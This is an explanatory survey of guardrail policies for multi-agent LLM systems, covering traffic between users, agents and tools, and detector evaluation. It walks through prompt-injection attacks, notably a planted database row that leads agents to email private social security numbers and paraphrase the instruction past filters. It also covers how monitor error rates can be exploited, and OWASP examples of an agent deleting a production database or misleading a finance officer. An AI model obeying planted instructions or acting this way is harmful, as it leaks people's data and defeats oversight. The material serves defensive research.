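# Guardrail policies for user-to-agent, agent-to-tool and agent-to-agent traffic in multi-agent systems

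## What travels between users, agents and tools, and what is a guardrail?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling other software in a loop. It reads a request, calls a program, reads the result and decides on the next call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The programs the agent calls, such as those that search the emails and write the file, are its tools. In a multi-agent system, several agents share the work. Often one of them, the orchestrator, takes the user's request, hands parts of it to the others and combines the results.

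A multi-agent system carries three kinds of traffic, or surfaces: user-to-agent, agent-to-tool and agent-to-agent. Each includes replies. Much of this traffic is ordinary language, and a language model may act on an instruction that appears anywhere in it, so developers add guardrails. A guardrail is a check outside the acting model that inspects a message or an action and allows, changes, pauses or blocks it. A policy specifies which guardrails run on which traffic and what happens after a violation.

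### One workflow, message by message

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a small application that uses all three surfaces. A user asks for statistics by department and names a person who should get a summary by email. The orchestrator asks a database agent to retrieve the statistics with its query tool, and a notification agent to send the summary with its email tool. If every request gets a reply, ten messages pass between the user, agents and tools.

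| Step | From | To | Content | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Orchestrator | The request and the recipient | User-to-agent |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Database agent | A request for the statistics | Agent-to-agent |
| 3 | Database agent | Query tool | A database query | Agent-to-tool |
| 4 | Query tool | Database agent | The rows found | Agent-to-tool |
| 5 | Database agent | Orchestrator | The statistics | Agent-to-agent |
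| 6 | Orchestrator | Notification agent | The summary and the recipient | Agent-to-agent |
| 7 | Notification agent | Mail tool | An address and the text of the email | Agent-to-tool |
| 8 | Mail tool | Notification agent | A receipt or an error | Agent-to-tool |
| 9 | Notification agent | Orchestrator | Word that the email went out | Agent-to-agent |
| 10 | Orchestrator | User | The final answer | User-to-agent |

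The user takes part in only two of the ten. A filter on the chat window, which is where most people would think to put one, never touches the other eight. (Kachuee and colleagues built a test version of this workflow and permitted exactly nine directed connections among its six participants. The tenth is presumably the receipt, since their mail service was a dummy.)

Some traffic comes before step 1, because an agent has to learn which tools and other agents exist. Two open standards cover this traffic and much of what follows.

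The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to find and call tools. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a structured interface between the application that hosts the model and outside tool servers, which independent parties may write and distribute. The application sends a `tools/list` request and gets back a catalogue of tools with their descriptions. To use one, it sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, so step 3 would name the query tool and carry the query as an argument. In the revision announced in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each web request also carries the method and the tool's name in its header, where a gateway (a proxy through which an operator routes traffic to apply policy in one place) can read them without opening the body. The header shows that the database agent is running a query,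 but not which query.

The Model Context Protocol does not require a person to approve each tool call. The specification's page on tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes them as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them based on its own understanding of the situation. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but the protocol does not prescribe how.

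Agent2Agent (A2A) is the corresponding standard for delegation between agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the four objects that the standard defines. An agent card is a published file that describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A message carries text, files or structured data. A task is the unit of work, with an identifier and a state such as "working", "input required" or "completed". An artifact is whatever the task produced. In step 6, the orchestrator reads the notification agent's card and sends it a message. The notification agent may then open a task, whose state the orchestrator can follow until the task ends. A2A assumes that the remote agent is opaque, so the orchestrator can see its messages but not its tools, memory, model, plan or internal steps.

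The two standards overlap somewhat. According to A2A Project's *A2A and MCP*, an agent could offer some of its skills through MCP if they are simple enough to invoke like a tool. The notification agent is a plausible candidate. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, bases the distinction on the interaction, not on the code behind the endpoint. An operator who sorts traffic by protocol alone could therefore classify step 6 as agent-to-tool and overlook that another language model, with its own tools, will read it.

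### Calls to the model

The call to the language model is another path, easy to forget because it belongs to no surface. Each time an agent has to decide what to do next, the application sends text to a model and gets text back. According to Chen and colleagues, the text sent includes the user's intent, retrieved content, stored memory, tool descriptions and the results of earlier actions. The model call therefore carries copies of what arrived on all the surfaces.

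In the example, if each agent calls its model once for every message it receives, the workflow needs seven model calls: three for the orchestrator and two each for the database and notification agents. If the agents also keep their history, text from the database rows can appear in five of those calls, first in one by the database agent and then in two each by the orchestrator and the notification agent.

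A check on model calls therefore has a lot to read, which is useful, but it is hard to trace where each piece came from. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a browser can usually identify the address a script came from and restrict the script accordingly, whereas the source of an instruction in an agent's context is hard to establish. By the third orchestrator call, two models may have paraphrased a sentence that came from a database row.

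### What a guardrail takes in and gives back

Kachuee and colleagues describe the input to a guardrail as an event with five parts: a type, a sender, a receiver, a payload and the observable context. Their guardrail function takes the current event, the events before it and the owner's policy, which includes a written contract for each agent's role. It returns a finding on whether the event violates the policy and one of four decisions on what to do about it. "Allow" lets the event through, "reflect" gives the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, "confirm" pauses the event until the user approves it, and "block" stops it. Other guardrails change the payload, for instance by removing content irrelevant to the user's question.

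In step 7, the type is a tool invocation, the sender is the notification agent, the receiver is the mail tool, and the payload is an address with some text. To decide whether the email should go out, the guardrail also needs the context, particularly the request from step 1 in which the user named a recipient. The sender matters just as much. "Send the full table to this address" is an order if the user writes it in step 1, but very probably an attack if it appears inside a row in step 4.

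Context is also the part a check in the middle of the network is most likely to lack. The July revision of MCP removed protocol-level sessions, so a proxy that reads one tool call has no session identifier to group it with earlier calls, unless the application supplies its own.

A guardrail can judge an event in two ways. A deterministic check is code that always gives the same answer for the same input, such as a check against an allowlist, a schema or a signature. Kachuee and colleagues give two examples from the email workflow. Code can reject a message sent straight from the database agent to the mail service, since no such route should exist, and it can reject a message in a format the receiver does not accept. A semantic check uses a model or classifier to judge what the content means, for example whether the summary in step 6 discloses private records.

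Semantic checks are needed because a harmful request can be well formed. Kachuee and colleagues report a test in which an attacker who claimed to be a director of e-learning turned a task about one student's quiz into a request for every student's data. The deterministic checks passed the request because its format was valid and the capability was permitted, but a semantic check against the agent's role blocked it.

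But a semantic check is sometimes wrong, and an attacker can search for its errors. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, which leaves 1% that an attacker can exploit. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one past the monitor. Real attempts are not independent, but that may not help the defender, since an attacker can learn from each refusal. Christodorescu and colleagues add that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy correctly, whereas engineers can prove this for some conventional mechanisms.

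Kachuee and colleagues prefer to write rules as code wherever a requirement allows it. But the most important rule in the example is that the email may go only to the recipient the user named, and no developer can fill in that name in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as a general feature of agents. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, whereas an agent's proper permissions depend on a request the user has not typed yet. Software can easily compare the address in step 7 with one extracted from that request, but extracting it requires judgement.

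### Deciding and enforcing

The decision point is where a guardrail works out what should happen to an event, and the enforcement point is where a component holds, changes or releases it. The two may sit in the same program or on different machines, and a decision has no effect until it is enforced. MAS-Guard has a setting that separates them. In "shadow" mode it logs the decision it would have taken and lets the event pass, while in "enforce" mode it applies the decision. An operator can run shadow mode for a while to see how often a new policy would have interfered, but the policy protects nobody during that time.

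An enforcement point must intercept an action before it happens. Kachuee and colleagues call an agent instrumentable if its runtime offers hooks that let developers attach checks to its tool calls and their results. If the notification agent instead belongs to an outside company and the orchestrator reaches it through A2A, the system's owner cannot see steps 7 and 8. The owner can inspect what goes to the agent in step 6 and what comes back in step 9, but the email has already been sent by step 9, and a check at the boundary cannot undo that, as Kachuee and colleagues acknowledge.

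This rests on an older principle of computer security, complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to a protected resource. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents make the principle hard to apply, because it assumes a layer at which an access has a recognisable meaning. Their example is an agent that operates a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks is useless, since a click at a given point on the screen may send an email or close an advertisement. One project they discuss, ceLLMate, instead enforces its rules on the browser's web requests, where the same click appears as a meaningful operation.

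A guardrail at a sensible layer may still miss some channels. AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems, defines seven channels through which data can leak. Kachuee and colleagues connected their guardrail to four of them: final outputs, messages between agents, tool inputs and tool outputs. That scope is reasonable for an experiment, but it is not complete mediation because it leaves out shared memory, logs and stored files.

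### Injection, and how testers keep score

Two attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, will come up repeatedly. A direct prompt injection is a user's own message that tries to override the agent's instructions. In one case that Kachuee and colleagues examine, the task is to research and summarise advances in quantum computing, but the request ends with an instruction to call a tool that steals a researcher's identity. An indirect prompt injection is hidden in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool result. In the email workflow, a database row could contain an instruction to send the private records to another address, without the user doing anything wrong or seeing anything odd.

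A guardrail cannot forbid all outside text from influencing an agent, because some of that influence is useful. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent has to summarise an issue in a software tracker, reads that the issue depends on a second one, and summarises both. Tool descriptions are also meant to change what an agent does. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish injection from useful adjustment by the provenance of the text that prompted the change and by how far the change goes.

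Testers measure guardrails mainly by attack success rate and utility. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks, or of their required steps, that the system completes. A false positive is legitimate traffic that a guardrail flags or blocks.

Suppose a tester runs the email workflow 200 times, half of them with an injected instruction in the database. Without a guardrail, 30 of the 100 attacks succeed and 60 of the 100 clean runs end with the right email. (Agents fail at many tasks even without a guardrail. In tests by Kachuee and colleagues, unguarded agents had an overall utility of between 50% and 59%.) With a guardrail, 5 attacks succeed and 57 clean runs end with the right email. The guardrail reduces the attack success rate from 30% to 5% and utility from 60% to 57%.

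If the guardrail wrongly flags 10 of the 1,000 messages in the 100 clean runs, its false positive rate is 1%, which is also the ceiling Kachuee and colleagues set when they tuned their own semantic checks. If those ten messages are in ten different runs, one run in ten has a false alarm. Perhaps four of those runs would have failed anyway and three recover after the interruption. The other three never deliver the email, which accounts for the three points of lost utility.

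These measures omit the work lost when a guardrail stops an attack, because Kachuee and colleagues measure utility only on runs without an attack. In the quantum-computing case, MAS-Guard blocked the user's message before any tool ran, so the attack failed, but the research did not get done either. Utility also depends on what the tester counts. In a run of the email workflow without an attack, a guardrail model called AgentDoG-1.5 allowed the database query but blocked the internal message that carried the result. The notification agent still sent its email, which said that the data were not available. Kachuee and colleagues scored the run as a failure, but it would have passed by the standard they use on two of their other benchmarks, where they count only whether the required tools ran.

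## How does the threat differ between a user, a tool and another agent?

An agent should treat the same sentence differently depending on whether it comes from a user, a tool or another agent. The table compares the three kinds of traffic on five points and describes requests and replies separately where they differ.

| | User-to-agent | Agent-to-tool | Agent-to-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the content | The user writes the requests. The agent's model writes the answers | The agent's model writes the calls. The results come from the tool, or from whoever wrote the data behind it, who may be a stranger | The sending agent's model, which may be paraphrasing a user, a tool result or a third agent |
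| What authority the sender has | The user may give instructions, within the user's own permissions and the operator's rules | A call may do what the task needs and the user is allowed to do. A result may give no instructions | A request carries the authority that someone delegated to the sender. A reply carries only information |
| What an attacker wants | To get the agent past the user's permissions, or to get a person to approve something harmful | To plant instructions in what the agent reads, or to turn a permitted tool to a harmful use | To reach another agent's tools and permissions, or to collect data that agents pass around |
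| How far harm spreads | Usually one session and one user's permissions | Everyone whose agent reads the planted text, and whatever their tools can change | Every agent that acts on the message, with all its tools |
| What a checker needs to know | Who the user is and what that user may ask for | For a call, what the user asked for. For a result, where the text came from | Who delegated what, and what the user originally asked for |

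### Who may give instructions

Users are supposed to give instructions. In the email workflow, for example, the user may tell the orchestrator to email the statistics to anyone who is allowed to see them. A guardrail therefore has to check whether she is allowed to give a particular instruction, since merely detecting that her message contains one is of little use.

An agent should treat any instruction in a tool result, such as a database row, as data, like a name or a date. In one respect this makes tool results the easiest traffic to judge, because any instruction aimed at the agent is out of place. Some influence from results is useful, as with the linked issue in the software tracker, so a workable rule is that the agent may use a result to choose among actions the user's request already covers, but not to add a goal.

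A message from another agent is harder to judge because it usually contains both instructions and data. In step 6 of the workflow, the orchestrator asks the notification agent to send an email and supplies the summary to include. The notification agent should act on the request but only copy the summary. Both arrive in one message from the same sender, so if the summary includes a sentence from a database row, the notification agent can't detect that by checking who sent the message.

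The orchestrator's authority depends on what the user gave it. She asked for an email to one person, so the orchestrator can pass on a request for that email only. The orchestrator asked the database agent for statistics, and nobody authorized that agent to request emails, so its reply in step 5 should carry no more authority than a database row. A signature on the reply would prove that the database agent sent it, but not that the agent may ask for an email. To verify that permission, a checker needs a record of who delegated what, which neither the message text nor the sender's identity provides.

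### Where private data leak

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), the privacy benchmark on which Kachuee and colleagues tested their guardrail, measures leaks through several channels in the same systems. Its 1,000 scenarios are split evenly between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and each combines a task with a set of private fields. The median scenario has 29 private fields, of which the task needs three. A leak occurs when a private field that the task does not need appears in any channel. In one audited healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent gave the user an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent.

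Each scenario was run on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, yielding 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

| Channel | Surface | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | User-to-agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | User-to-agent | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Agent-to-agent | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | None of the three | 46.7% |
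| Tool inputs | Agent-to-tool | 62% to 86%, depending on the model |

Adding a second agent reduced leaks in final answers but increased leaks across the system as a whole. In 41.7% of runs, the final answer was clean but messages or memory leaked, so a filter on the chat window would have missed the leak. This share was highest in healthcare, at 62.4%. Messages between agents leaked more than final answers for all five models, although the rates varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of final answers and in the internal messages of 28.1% of runs. For Mistral Large, the rates were 47.5% and 96.2%.

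The figures for tool inputs come from a sample of only 100 scenarios per model, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. There is no rate for tool results, only a demonstration with one run per model in a deliberately flawed application.

"Leak" is also a strong word for some of this. El Yagoubi and colleagues say they measure breaches of data minimisation, the principle that an agent should share no more than the task requires, and that most of these are not breaches in the ordinary sense, since no outsider sees the data. They are less clear about what they counted. Their formal definition of a leak excludes the fields a task needs, but a table of working definitions treats sharing any private field between agents as unauthorised. If they used the table's definition, then some of the 68.8% is data that the agents had good reason to share.

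More surprisingly, attackers made little difference to leakage between agents. Half of the scenarios contain no attack, and in those, messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of runs, compared with 70.6% with a weak attacker and 66.3% with a strong one. These figures do not support the claim by El Yagoubi and colleagues that attacks push leakage well beyond what misconfiguration produces. The paper also reports a rate of 28% to 35% for four agent frameworks without attacks, and attributes the difference from 68.8% to the attacks. Since messages leaked about as often without an attacker, the difference must have another cause, perhaps the choice of scenarios.

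If that is right, the most common privacy problem in agent-to-agent traffic is ordinary oversharing. A detector for injected instructions would not flag the scheduling agent's message, because it contained none. To catch the oversharing, a checker would have to compare the fields in the message with those the second agent needed.

### Whose requests a model carries out

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, compared the surfaces by trying to get 18 models to install malware through three routes. In the direct route, the attacker asked an agent with terminal access to install it. In the retrieval route, an innocent user asked a question and the agent looked up a document with hidden instructions. In the peer route, one agent read such a document and passed the instructions to a second agent, which had terminal access.

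Of the 18 models, 17 installed the malware by the direct route, 15 by the retrieval route and all 18 by the peer route. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 each refused on at least one of the other routes but complied when a peer made the request. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and skip the caution they apply to people.

This conclusion is too strong for the experiment. A model counted as vulnerable if any one of up to 18 attempts, using six different wordings, succeeded. The percentages are therefore the share of models that failed at least once, and give little indication of how often a given model fails. A more serious problem is that the second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, so it didn't misjudge anyone's authority by obeying them. The first agent had already made the mistake when it took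 a command from a document and passed it on as if it came from the user.

A follow-up test by Lupinacci and colleagues supports this reading. They gave three of the models a tool that could only check whether a machine on the network responds. The direct and retrieval routes still worked on all three models, but the peer route failed on all three, because the second agent took from the request only the network address that its tool needed. When they gave the second agent a tool with more powerful options, the peer route worked again on all three. So no surface is the most dangerous in general, and a request from a peer is about as dangerous as the receiver's tools and job description allow.

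In both indirect routes, users still got a correct answer to their own question whenever the attack succeeded. Operators therefore can't rely much on users to notice and report these attacks.

### OWASP's ten risks, sorted by surface

In December, the security organisation OWASP (2025) published a wider list of ten critical risks for AI agents, sorted by kind rather than by surface. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, gives an example of each risk. We can use these examples to sort the risks by where the trouble enters and where the harm happens.

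| Entry | Example | Trouble enters through | Harm happens through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in an email makes an assistant send old emails and attachments outside the company | Tool result | Tool call |
| 2. Tool misuse | A crafted input makes an agent delete valid records as "old" | User message or tool result | Tool call |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | An agent's access token leaks to a less privileged agent, and an outsider uses that agent to expose private code | Agent message | Tool call |
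| 4. Supply chain vulnerabilities | A third-party tool returns text that suggests further actions, which the agent takes | Tool result | Tool call |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | A web page gets an agent to run a script | Tool result | Tool call |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Planted text stays in an assistant's memory and distorts its answers weeks later | Memory | Answer to the user |
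| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description and alters the instructions that pass through it | Agent message | Agent message |
| 8. Cascading failures | One agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and others shut systems down | Agent message | Tool call |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | An agent tells a finance officer that a fraudulent payment meets policy | Memory | Answer to the user |
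| 10. Rogue agents | A coding agent invents a maintenance task and deletes a production database | None of the three | Tool call |

In seven of the ten examples, the harm happens through a tool call, as expected, since an agent without tools can do little except talk. An operator who has time to guard only one kind of message could reasonably start with tool calls. But a check on those calls would miss the payment that the finance officer approved in person based on the agent's answer. Memory also complicates any policy organised by surface, because planted text can arrive through one surface and do damage through another weeks later.

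The threat in entry 8 can arise without an attacker. In the example, the first agent may just be mistaken, and the other agents then accept its alert as authoritative. A guardrail that checks the alert for signs of manipulation would miss this error because nobody manipulated the alert.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that its ten entries "are not theoretical risks", but they name an actual case for only six. They name none for entries 7 and 8, the two about messages between agents. Concern about these messages therefore rests more on experiments than concern about tool results does.

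### One attack across all three surfaces

The most instructive of these experiments, *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026), uses a system much like the email workflow, with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The database had a public table of employees and a private one with their social security numbers. The database agent could reach the private table only on behalf of a user with the right to see it. For anyone else, the system hid the table's existence from the agent. An attacker without that right therefore could not get the numbers by typing to the system, whatever the wording.

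The attack goes through the data instead. The attacker plants text in a field of the public table and waits.

1. A user who may see the private table asks an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in. The message is harmless.
2. The database agent queries the public table, and the result includes the planted text. A tool result now contains an instruction.
3. The database agent queries the private table. The user's permissions allow this call, but the question did not require it.
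4. The database agent replies to the orchestrator with the social security numbers and a request to send them on. Nobody asked for the numbers, and the database agent has no authority over emails.
5. The orchestrator asks the notification agent to email the numbers. Requesting emails is part of the orchestrator's job, but the user did not want one.
6. The notification agent calls the mail tool. The call is well formed, and the address belongs to the attacker.

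Access control worked as intended, but the numbers still leaked. An attack typed into the chat window runs with the attacker's own permissions, whereas an attack planted in text runs with the permissions of whoever reads it.

Naik and colleagues ran the attack 3,000 times on each of five models, varying the planted text, the user's question, the size of the database and whether the attacker knew how the tables were organised. They counted a success only if the right data reached the attacker's address. Depending on the setting, GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers once in every four to nine runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in every nine to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in every 17 to 56. The attack worked on o4-mini once in 3,000 runs and never on Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 98% of ordinary questions about the medium-sized database, but only about 64% with the planted text in place, so a user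 might have noticed something was wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4's record was not clean in a variant without a notification agent. In this variant, the planted text contained a request to put the private data in the public table, where the attacker could read them. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted when the database agent worked alone, but with an orchestrator above it, the attack succeeded once in every 78 to 500 runs. Other models showed no consistent pattern as the number of agents changed. Testing a model as a single agent is therefore a poor way to predict how it will behave in a group.

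Naik and colleagues warn that even a success rate of one in 500 could leak data within five days at a company of 100 people. This assumes that every employee asks one question a day, every question brings up the planted row and every employee is allowed to see the private table, which is true of few companies. The models in all three experiments also date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. The route matters more than the rates because the route depends on how the agents are connected.

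### Are these really three problems?

An attack like this may make the division into surfaces seem artificial. A single planted sentence caused every harmful message in the chain, and an attacker does not care which surface it crosses. Text from every surface also ends up in the next call to a model. AgentLeak appears to offer some support too, since its attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate whatever their target, from 78.9% for attacks through tools to 82.9% for attacks on the coordination between agents.

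The AgentLeak figures are weak evidence because they count any leak in an attacked run as a success for the attacker, and most runs leaked even without an attack. If the attacks made little difference, their success rates would look alike for that reason alone.

The rest of the objection is a good argument for letting checks on different surfaces share information, but not for applying the same check everywhere, because the six messages are wrong in different ways. In step 2, any instruction is a violation. In step 5, the notification agent should expect instructions from the orchestrator, so a rule strict enough to stop the planted text would also stop the orchestrator from delegating anything. In step 3, the problem is a permitted query that does not fit the question, and there is no suspicious text to find.

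A check on one surface can also leave the others unprotected. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested an output sanitiser, which removes private data from final answers. It cut leaks in those answers from 48% to 1%, but leaks through messages and memory stayed at 31% because the sanitiser didn't process them.

An attack can become harder to recognise as it passes between agents. Naik and colleagues tested mixed systems, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini running the agents below it. The attack succeeded once in every six to 16 runs, even though it had never worked when Claude Sonnet 4 ran every agent. With the two models swapped, it succeeded at most once in 84 runs, and never in four of the six settings. Naik and colleagues explain that GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the planted instruction before passing it up, so the orchestrator received a plausible request from another agent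 with no sign of where the instruction came from. A filter that recognises the planted text in a database row could easily miss the paraphrase one message later. After that, a checker has to compare the requested action with what the user asked for.

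## Why not apply one set of rules to all traffic?

An operator who accepts that users, tools and agents pose different threats can still reasonably prefer one policy for all of them, with the same guardrails at the same settings on every message. For some rules, this is the correct choice.

### The case for one policy

One policy is easier to audit because the auditor reads a single configuration and does not have to work out how three interact. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* describes a product in which a developer defines the controls once for a whole workflow. They cover prompts, tool calls and model outputs without changing the code of the agents or tools.

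A single policy also makes it harder to leave a route unchecked by mistake. Besides the output sanitiser, El Yagoubi and colleagues tested two classifiers from Meta, Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, in their default configurations. The classifiers cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 6% and 8%, but cut leaks through messages and memory only from 31% to 30% and 29%. If every route had the same checks, a new agent would have them from its first day without anyone having to remember to add them.

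The rule against leaking secrets can also be the same on every surface, because an API key, which software uses to log in to a service, does the same damage whether it leaks through an answer, an email or a message to another agent. The example code in OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guide for developers, searches both a tool's input and its output for "sk-", the prefix of OpenAI's own keys.

These arguments are strong for rules that should give the same answer for every kind of traffic, but weak for semantic checks, most clearly for prompt-injection detectors.

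### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean messages. An operator runs it on two surfaces that carry two million messages each. Attacks make up one in 1,000 messages on the first surface and one in 20,000 on the second.

| | 1 attack in 1,000 | 1 attack in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 2,000 | 100 |
| Attacks caught | 1,900 | 95 |
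| Clean messages flagged | 19,980 | 19,999 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8.7% | 0.5% |

If p is the share of messages that are attacks, the detector's precision (the share of its alarms that are real attacks) is 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.01(1 − p)). The detector has the same error rates on both surfaces, but on the first a reviewer reads about 12 alarms for each real attack among them, and on the second about 212.

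The detector would need a false positive rate of 0.05%, a twentieth of its current rate, for its flags to be correct as often on the second surface as on the first. The operator can lower the rate by raising the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a message, but the detector would then miss more attacks. Using the higher threshold on the first surface too would mean missing attacks there unnecessarily.

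Differences in cost could cancel this out. An operator minimizes expected cost by flagging a message when its score is more common among attacks than among clean messages by a factor greater than (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed attack) × (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of messages that are attacks. The value of (1 − p)/p is 999 on the first surface and 19,999 on the second, so one threshold suits both only if a missed attack costs about twenty times as much, relative to a false alarm, on the second surface as on the first. That could happen if the second surface carries payments, for example, but it would be a coincidence.

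The effect is just as large with real detectors. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, one tuned detector's precision falls from 89% when one input in 10 is an attack to 7% when one in 1,000 is. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against deception, recommends reporting precision separately wherever base rates differ, such as for each type of requested action. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions as a partial remedy, since attacks make up a larger share of those.

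Few operators know their base rates. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They reviewed the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. At that rate, fewer than one in 1,000 of the example detector's alarms would be correct. The true rate is probably higher, because a keyword search finds only attacks in familiar wording. A web crawl also cannot reach private databases, mailboxes or messages between agents, whose base rates could be very different.

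### Detectors on unfamiliar text

The example generously assumes that the detector's error rates are the same on both surfaces. Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On* and found that error rates differed between the surfaces.

Liu used two sets of simulated tasks: AgentDojo, which covers office work, banking, travel and Slack, and τ-bench, which covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both come with the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or an attacker, so every result was harmless, and then added attacks to measure detection. BIPIA, an older benchmark, supplied a third set of attacks hidden in emails, tables and answers about code.

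The table gives results for five of the detectors. The false positive rates are at each detector's default threshold. For the detection rates, Liu set a separate threshold for each detector and each set of attacks, so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless text.

| Detector | False positives: ordinary text | False positives: AgentDojo | False positives: τ-bench | Caught: AgentDojo | Caught: τ-bench | Caught: BIPIA |
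|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Across all 15 detectors, false-positive rates on harmless tool results ranged from zero to over 90%, and a detector's rate on ordinary text did not predict its rate on tool results. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a tool result that confirmed a password update. If every alarm stopped the task, PIGuard would have stopped 60% of the AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present, because a task usually has several tool results and a false alarm on any one of them would stop it.

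PIGuard did well on BIPIA because its developers had trained it on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the results containing the other nine. Nine instructions are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results show no sign that training on an attack's wording helps when the text around it has a new form.

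The results do not rule out a single detector for everything. Prompt Guard 2 and Horizon-Labs rarely raised false alarms on any of the harmless text, and a detector's false positive rank on one set of agent tasks was a fair guide to its rank on the other. But neither caught even 40% of the BIPIA attacks. An operator who wants one detector therefore has to test it on every surface, and its score on user prompts is a poor substitute. (The tool results were synthetic and the attacks were fixed, so real detection rates against an attacker who adapts would be lower.)

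One of Liu's smaller experiments provides the most direct argument for treating surfaces differently. The Sheltron detector accepts a label for the source of each text. When Liu labelled harmless tool results as tool results instead of "other", the false positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4% on τ-bench and from 28.6% to 10.6% on AgentDojo. However, the label did not reliably improve detection. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, Sheltron caught 20.1% of AgentDojo attacks when they were labelled as tool results and 30.3% when they were labelled "other".

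Guardrails also have trouble with code and web pages. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless excerpts from README files, the introductory documents of software projects, but 5.6% after Liu removed the markup. Sheltron caught 87% of the BIPIA attacks that change how an agent answers the user's question, but 16% of one group of attacks on code. A general-purpose model had the opposite weakness. When Liu asked it whether a text would make the assistant do something the user had not requested, it caught 61% of the same code attacks but 1% of the attacks that change the answer.

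Newer and larger models reduce the problem without removing it. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injected web pages, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 flagged between 19% and 28% of harmless pages when used as detectors. GPT-6 Astra ranked first in all three text formats of the same pages, but the ranking of the other strong models changed with the format. Converting pages to Markdown lowered detection by 14 to 16 points for some subtle attacks, but by only 4 points for attacks that openly told the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

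The best evidence on records of what agents did comes from guardrails that look for harmful content and policy violations in general. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) started with a small guardrail model built for prompts and responses. They rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several forms, such as a conversation, a log of one agent's tool use and a log of several agents at work, and trained the model on all of them. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful cases caught and has a maximum of 100, rose by 57 points on records of long agent runs and by 61 on a test of policy violations. The original model must therefore have scored below 44 on the first and below 40 on the second.

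The retrained model lost only 0.35 points on average on ordinary prompts and responses. This is the best evidence for uniform rules, since it suggests that one small model can learn several kinds of traffic if its developers train it on all of them. But it doesn't justify using the same threshold for every kind. Every public guardrail that Pham and colleagues tested had a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format, so a score of 0.9 can be trustworthy on one surface and close to meaningless on another. None of their three tests of unfamiliar formats was specifically about messages between agents, so how well detectors transfer to that surface remains mostly a guess.

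### Harmless text that looks like an instruction

Much harmless text contains the words that trigger injection detectors. In the web search by Khodayari and colleagues, 15,785 of the 27,860 matches were not injections, and these included tutorials, documentation and code samples. A rule that blocked the same phrases everywhere would have stopped more harmless text than attacks.

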